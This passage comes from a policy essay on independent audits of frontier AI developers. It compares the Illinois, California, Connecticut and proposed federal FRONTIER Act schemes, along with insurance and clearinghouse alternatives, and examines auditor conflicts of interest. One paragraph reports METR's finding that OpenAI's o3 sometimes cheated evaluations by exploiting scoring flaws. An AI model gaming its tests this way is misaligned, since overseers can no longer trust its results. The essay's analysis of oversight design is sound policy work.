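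The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can first remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe and justify these cuts. State officials receive the same redacted version, and the Act gives them no clear right to the full one, so there may be nobody outside the company who can judge whether a cut was justified.

The audit provision does not limit how often a developer can change auditors, and it does not cover a developer that dismisses an auditor partway through an audit. The duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report, so a developer that learns of bad findings early might be able to start again with another auditor, which would be a form of rating shopping.

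The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A thorough audit could well cost the developer more than the first fine for skipping it. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor that signs off without examining the developer. A developer could perhaps sue its auditor over bad work, but it has little reason to complain about a lenient audit.

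A bill in the New York State Senate would create a similar yearly check, again by a verifier that the developer hires.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California instead regulated the auditors first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 creates IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

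California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that take into account poor records, misleading reports and conflicts of interest. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so employees of the assessed companies will help shape the standards for their assessors.

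Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The main incentive is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system must treat an audit under the approved standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

Under the first version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Such a certificate would be valuable to a developer even if it were inaccurate, much like the "regulatory license" that Frank Partnoy saw in credit ratings. Legislators removed the presumption. They also dropped a proposed state commission, which would have published a minimum standard and a more demanding safety standard, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft.

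Weakening the legal benefit of a certificate makes an undeserved one less harmful, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for certification. New York City's hiring law shows that few companies might produce an audit even when the law requires one in some cases.

AB 1405 applies to anyone who checks whether a company's AI controls comply with California law. From January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final text, which bars auditors from evaluating a system or control they helped to design. Andersen's work on the Raptors would have broken this rule. Auditors must also list in their reports anything they could not examine.

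An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are still working on the audit. An auditor who wants to work for an AI company therefore still has a reason to please it, as Andersen's staff had to please Enron.

The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law does not require anybody to publish it. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint and remove it from the register, but unlike the PCAOB, it has no duty to inspect a sample of audits. Clients are unlikely to complain about leniency, so complaints will have to come from people such as the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of AB 1405's independence rules, and the state accountancy board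 handles complaints about these accountants.

### Connecticut: verifiers who propose their own standards

One section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot scheme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs).

An applicant has to name the harms it wants to prevent. For each one, it proposes what counts as an acceptable risk, how to measure it and what level a model should reach, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). This lets the state compare several approaches before settling on one. But a developer could choose the IVO with the easiest standard, unless the department rejects easy standards at the start.

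A company that passes can use the result as evidence in a lawsuit over injury or property damage, but only for the specific risk the IVO checked. The company loses this benefit if it was reckless, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. The result is inadmissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

The department can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. That gives the IVO a reason to be accurate. But the state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins, which is too soon to learn much about rare harms.

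### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large developers to buy a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). A new under secretary of commerce would license the IVOs, which would have to be independent of the AI industry.

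Unlike the Illinois auditor, an IVO would judge whether the developer's plan and safeguards were good enough. Its work would follow a fixed cycle:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will carry out the corrections that the report recommends.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
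4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a response that includes this opinion. It also publishes the report, with redactions that the under secretary can review.

If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend use of the model.

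Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time makes it harder for the developer to get the findings softened before the government sees them. An IVO could still discuss a draft with the developer beforehand, but it would have to sign a statement that it had left nothing material out of the report.

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This is close to Gujarat's back-checks, but the government would not have to use the power. The results would also be harder to interpret than a second pollution reading, because the bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could disagree widely about whether a developer's protections meet that standard. Even if the under secretary ordered a repeat of every six-monthly report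 on one developer, it would take 16 years to reach the 32 back-checks in the earlier example.

The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient correction, which the developer then failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look carefully, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness in case one later proves serious. Credit ratings seem to have become less informative in a similar way after the Dodd-Frank Act.

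Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A negligent IVO would owe nothing. The argument for this immunity is that few firms would take the work without it, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But the immunity also means that a careless IVO would have little to lose except its licence.

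The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the Illinois Act among the laws the bill targets. If the bill passed before 2028, the first compulsory audits in Illinois might never take place.

### A market with very few clients

The bill's top tier would probably cover fewer than ten companies, which weakens the reputation argument. If the chance of exposure were 5%, reputation would deter an IVO only if it feared losing more than 20 clients that paid equal fees, and no IVO could have that many. Even at a 20% chance, it would have to fear losing more than five.

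A specialist IVO would also depend heavily on each client. An IVO with three equal clients would get a third of its income from each, a far larger share than Andersen got from Enron. A Big Four firm would depend less on the fee and have a larger business to protect, but it might already be auditing the same company's accounts or hoping to sell it other services.

An IVO therefore needs some other reason to be strict. The risk of losing its licence could be one, if the government is willing to revoke it. But with only two or three IVOs able to do the work, a regulator might hesitate to close one. The FRONTIER Act would at least have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

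### What developers allow now

No American law yet requires frontier developers to have their catastrophic risks audited. For now, outside evaluators see only what the companies agree to show them.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how they behave, and Apollo Research, another specialist evaluator, have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. They test by agreement with the developer, which can limit their time and access.

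An evaluator who works under an agreement with an AI developer needs the developer's continued consent, unlike a bank examiner, who answers to a government regulator and whom the bank cannot dismiss. If the agreement also lets the developer delay publication of the evaluator's report, the delay matters most just before a release, when unfavourable findings could still change what the company or its customers do.

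METR has generally declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted credits for using their models. It has still published unwelcome findings. In April 2025, for example, it reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes cheated on METR's tests by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

That is some evidence that credits do not stop evaluators from reporting problems. But the finding did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. An evaluator faces a harder test when it finds something serious enough to delay a release and expects to need access from the same company the next year. Access can then influence the evaluator as much as a fee, because it has nothing to evaluate without it.

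Several groups have tried to set standards for this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes rules on conflicts of interest and four "assurance levels". The lowest is a time-limited review of a particular system, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would help readers see how thoroughly an auditor had checked, which an ordinary certificate does not show. But a developer could still choose which level to pay for.

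Another standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and disclosure. An evaluator can point to it when a company asks for unusual restrictions, and is in a stronger position if its rivals have accepted the same terms. The standard's weakness is that evaluators set their own rules, as American auditors did before 2002.

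### Private regulators and the case for competition

The idea of IVOs owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their proposal for "regulatory markets", a government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for their business. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator that does not achieve that level.

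AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out the case for private verifiers before criticising it. On this view, legislators and officials understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and any detailed rules they write will soon be out of date. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods, since slow or clumsy ones will lose business. Dean Ball, who has argued for a version of the idea, compares it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation.

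Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds. The bill does not write technical standards into law, so IVOs could change their tests as models improve. This is an advantage over Illinois, where an auditor who finds that a test has become useless may still have to record that the developer ran it as promised.

The claim about competition is weaker because verifiers would compete for developers, who may value leniency as well as skill, as bond issuers may have done when Fitch competed for their business. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would enforce a minimum standard and verifiers would compete on cost and skill above it. That works only if the government can tell which verifiers meet the standard.

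The government could not learn from catastrophes alone whether a verifier was lax. Suppose a lax verifier has three clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, while a strict verifier would have cut that chance to 0.1%. The lax verifier has a 74% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and its record would then look exactly like the strict one's. To tell them apart sooner, the government would have to inspect the verifiers' working papers, repeat their tests or plant known flaws for them to find. All of these require officials who understand the technology, and the shortage of such officials was the reason for using private verifiers. However, checking a sample of the work takes fewer experts than doing all of it.

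A verifier's expertise can also come with conflicts of interest, because the people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. An independence rule strict enough to prevent ties like those between Andersen and Enron would exclude some of the most capable candidates.

### Making insurers bear the cost of mistakes

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay if a model caused harm for which its developer was legally responsible, so it would want to know how risky the model was and would charge careless developers more. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money, which no rating agency did when securities it had rated AAA failed.

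The precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which was backed by insurance companies that had to pay for the fires bad products caused. The Institute for Law & AI adds that homeowners spend too little on fireproofing because they gain nothing from the protection it gives their neighbours, while a company that insures the whole street gains from all of it. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

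Insurers so far seem reluctant to take on this role. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them limit cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Mosaic, another insurer, called the technology too much of a "black box". These policies mostly concern businesses that use AI, but the risks of training a frontier model are even harder to estimate.

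CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies the main difficulty as a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models a client is running or whether the safeguards it claims to have exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to set prices but not to verify their clients' security.

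Some insurers may prefer not to inspect their clients' systems. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by a writer who used to work in cyber insurance, explains that an insurer can be sued for negligence if it finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it. Clients fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute over a claim. Both problems would make an insurer more like the auditor who skips a test than like Underwriters Laboratories. A law could reduce them by requiring inspections and protecting what the inspectors learn.

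Another problem is that insurers have too little incentive to prevent losses larger than their capital. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $5 billion of capital can lose only $5 billion before it goes bankrupt, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year, and it has a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. A group of insurers could share the risk and bring in more capital. The government could instead cover losses above a limit and charge for it, but then an official would have to set the price of the largest risks.

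Fires were also common enough for insurers to learn which products were dangerous. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so insurers would have to rely on near misses and tests, as IVOs would.

Developers would still choose their insurers, so an insurer could win business by underestimating the risk. It would eventually lose money on the mistake, but the managers who sold the cheap policies might have collected their bonuses and left by then. American life insurers' use of generous private credit ratings also shows that insurers do not always want strict assessments.

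Compulsory insurance is therefore more promising for moderate, frequent harms than for the catastrophes that most of the 2026 laws address. It also works only if developers are liable. If a certificate protected a developer from lawsuits, which the first version of SB 813 would have made more likely, the developer's insurer would have less to lose and so less reason to scrutinize the developer.

### Taking the choice away from developers

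Under a funding clearinghouse, developers would still pay for audits but would no longer choose their auditors. Each company would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and an independent board would use the money to hire auditors and assign them. This would apply Gujarat's pooled payment to AI. Senator Al Franken proposed the same basic design for rating structured securities.

Illinois is already set to charge each large developer a share of the state's cost of running its Act. Legislators could add the cost of the audits to that charge without creating a new kind of tax. The auditors would then have to please the board instead of a client, and developers would lobby over who sat on it.

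Random assignment suits AI audits less well than pollution audits. A Gujarat auditor could sample any factory's chimney after some training, but frontier evaluators specialise. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people, and Goodfire for examining models' internal workings. An auditor also needs months to learn a company's systems and must earn enough trust to see its most valuable secrets. The board could assign a lead auditor by lot for several years and let it hire specialists. The FRONTIER Act has useful rules for this arrangement. Under the bill, an IVO could subcontract parts of its work but would remain responsible for all of it.

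With only three or four qualified lead auditors, a developer would soon know all of them, and an auditor might hope for a job or a consulting contract from a company it was assigned to. The board would need to ban both for some years after an audit. It would also need to dismiss poor auditors, since guaranteed work removes the commercial pressure to be efficient or to develop better tests. To address this, the Gujarat researchers had some audits rechecked and paid auditors for accuracy. Many AI tests are easy to repeat if the second auditor can use the same version of the model, but it is not easy to recheck judgements about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient.

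Governments could also employ auditors directly. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some companies' models by agreement. A public auditor with legal powers could demand access and would not depend on any developer for income. It could also see secrets that a company would hesitate to show to a private firm with other clients in the industry.

The usual objection to government auditors is that they would be hard to hire, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. Fees from developers could fund competitive salaries if the law allowed it. But public inspectors can also hope for jobs in the industry, as KPMG's stolen inspection lists showed, and they can be deferential without receiving a fee, as BaFin was towards Wirecard. A government that sees its AI companies as assets in a contest with other countries could be tempted to protect them. Its priorities can also change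 with an election, whereas several private auditors are unlikely to change course together.

A government could leave the main audits to private firms and have a small public team repeat a random sample of their tests. This would take far fewer experts than doing every audit itself, and firms that invented results or tested carelessly would still risk being caught. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order such repeats, but it would not require any, nor would it require a different IVO to carry them out.
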